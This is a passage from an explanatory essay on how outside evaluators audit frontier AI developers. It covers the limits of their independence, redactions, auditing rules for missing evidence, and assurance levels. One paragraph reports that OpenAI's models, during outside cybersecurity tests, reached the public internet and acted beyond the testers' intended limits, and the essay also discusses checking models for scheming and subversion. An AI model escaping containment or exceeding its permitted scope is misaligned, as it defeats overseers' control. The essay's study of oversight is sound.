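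Still, Gyges is right that refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent. By Industrial Heat's account, the buyer paid the E-Cat's referee, but the referee was the inventor's friend, and his results favoured the inventor. At METR, friendship with people at the companies is more likely to affect small decisions, such as whether a criticism is worth arguing over, than to produce a false report. METR has acknowledged something close to this about its early 2026 report on four developers, saying that one reason it let companies leave the project without an announcement was that it needed good relations with them. Very few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and most of them have worked with, studied with or lived near people at the companies. For now, evaluators without those ties would often know less.

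The objection about power is harder to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, government officials who work inside the banks they supervise, but a bank can't remove its examiners. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to have evaluators on the premises, so either company could end an arrangement by withdrawing access or declining to renew it. Doing so would cause some embarrassment and perhaps breach a contract. The evaluators' main protection is that they could tell the public that the company had ended the arrangement. This gives them more influence over a company that has advertised their presence than over one that never invited them.

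### Why the companies hold things back

Both companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Details of a model's weaknesses could help someone misuse it, and details of its training could help a competitor. A competitor that catches up faster may also push everyone to hurry, so a company worried about the pace of AI can argue that keeping these details secret is a safety measure. A company that wants to keep its methods secret for other reasons can use the same argument.

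Outside testing has also gone wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had reached the public internet and acted beyond the testers' intended limits during cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners. The testers were using versions with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of such tests, isolates them and handles incidents.

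These incidents are a good reason to be careful about where a powerful model runs and who can connect it to the internet. They support having evaluators work in the developer's building, as both companies have done, instead of sending them the model. But they don't justify barring on-site evaluators from reading internal messages or speaking to employees who aren't on a list, because neither activity enables a model to break into anyone's computer.

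### How an auditor treats missing evidence

International Standard on Auditing 705, which many countries use, sets out what a financial auditor must do when she meets a scope limitation, meaning that evidence about a company's accounts is missing.

The auditor first asks whether the part of the accounts she couldn't check could contain a material error, meaning one large enough to affect the decisions of somebody relying on the accounts. If it could, but the possible effects are confined to one part of the accounts, she must qualify her opinion. She might write that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of errors in the stock at one warehouse, which she couldn't count. If the possible errors are material and pervasive, meaning they could undermine the accounts as a whole, she must disclaim, which means giving no opinion.

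The rule is stricter when the managers caused the problem. The auditor must ask them to remove the restriction and, if they refuse, tell the board. If the effects could be pervasive, she should resign if that is practicable and legal. Under the American standard for listed companies, auditors should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client has significantly restricted their work. A company therefore can't block an audit and still get a clean report. If Theranos had hired an auditor and then withheld its bank records, investors would have received a disclaimer or no report at all.

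METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted for the public and could form an opinion from it, so the redactions are not a scope limitation in this sense. Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either, but people accept their opinions because auditors need a licence, follow published standards, can be sued, and must open their files to inspectors. METR isn't subject to a system like this, so readers who can't see the evidence are relying on its reputation alone.

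If OpenAI refused to give Transluce a set of transcripts, that would be a scope limitation. Transluce has promised to report refusals, and Apollo has negotiated the right to report them. An AI version of the auditing rule would turn that right into a duty and attach a consequence to it. Apollo might then have to write that it found no attempted subversion in the records of internal use it examined, that OpenAI had withheld the records of certain teams, and that it gives no opinion on those teams. If OpenAI wouldn't disclose whether training had penalised models for writing down bad intentions, the gap would be pervasive, because it would cast doubt on every conclusion drawn from reading the chain of thought. Apollo would have to withhold its opinion on all those conclusions.

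The comparison has limits. A company's accounts are a finite set of figures, and auditors have had more than a century to agree on what evidence each one needs. Nobody has agreed how many transcripts are enough to conclude that a model doesn't scheme against its developer. An evaluator who applied the rule honestly today might have to qualify every opinion, and readers would soon stop noticing the qualifications. Evaluators also use different methods. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which is itself in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, said in October that this makes their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported.

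Audit opinions would be easier to compare if each came with a grade for how much the audit could have found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". They run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. With these levels, a reader could tell a six-week review from a much deeper audit without studying the contract.

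The arrangements at OpenAI are nearer the bottom of this scale than the top, since they last weeks or months and OpenAI decides which records the evaluators get. METR's access at Anthropic is broader and has no announced end. But METR still works largely from records made by the company's own systems, and six people couldn't rule out a determined deception by a company of that size. Nothing suggests that either company is attempting one. The highest level would matter most for an agreement between rivals or between countries, where each side would have a strong reason to cheat.

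### What the companies must do

Almost all of this is voluntary. In the White House Accord, the companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company that missed that deadline would break its promise but not the law. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know everything the auditors should check.

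OpenAI already counts its four pilots towards the Accord. If pilots like these are enough, a company can satisfy the Accord with a short assessment of a subject it helped choose, with redactions it requested.

Illinois has gone further with a law signed in July 2026, which makes it the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From then on, a developer covered by the law won't be able to avoid an audit by ending a contract. An annual audit still differs from having evaluators in the building all year, and its value will depend on what the auditors may see and whether they must report any request a company refuses.

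It is also undecided who should pay the evaluators. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of December 15 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A common fund that every large developer had to pay into would remove the concern about Accenture's fee, but not the one about METR's friendships. Unless the evaluators also had a legal right of access, a company could still ask them to leave.
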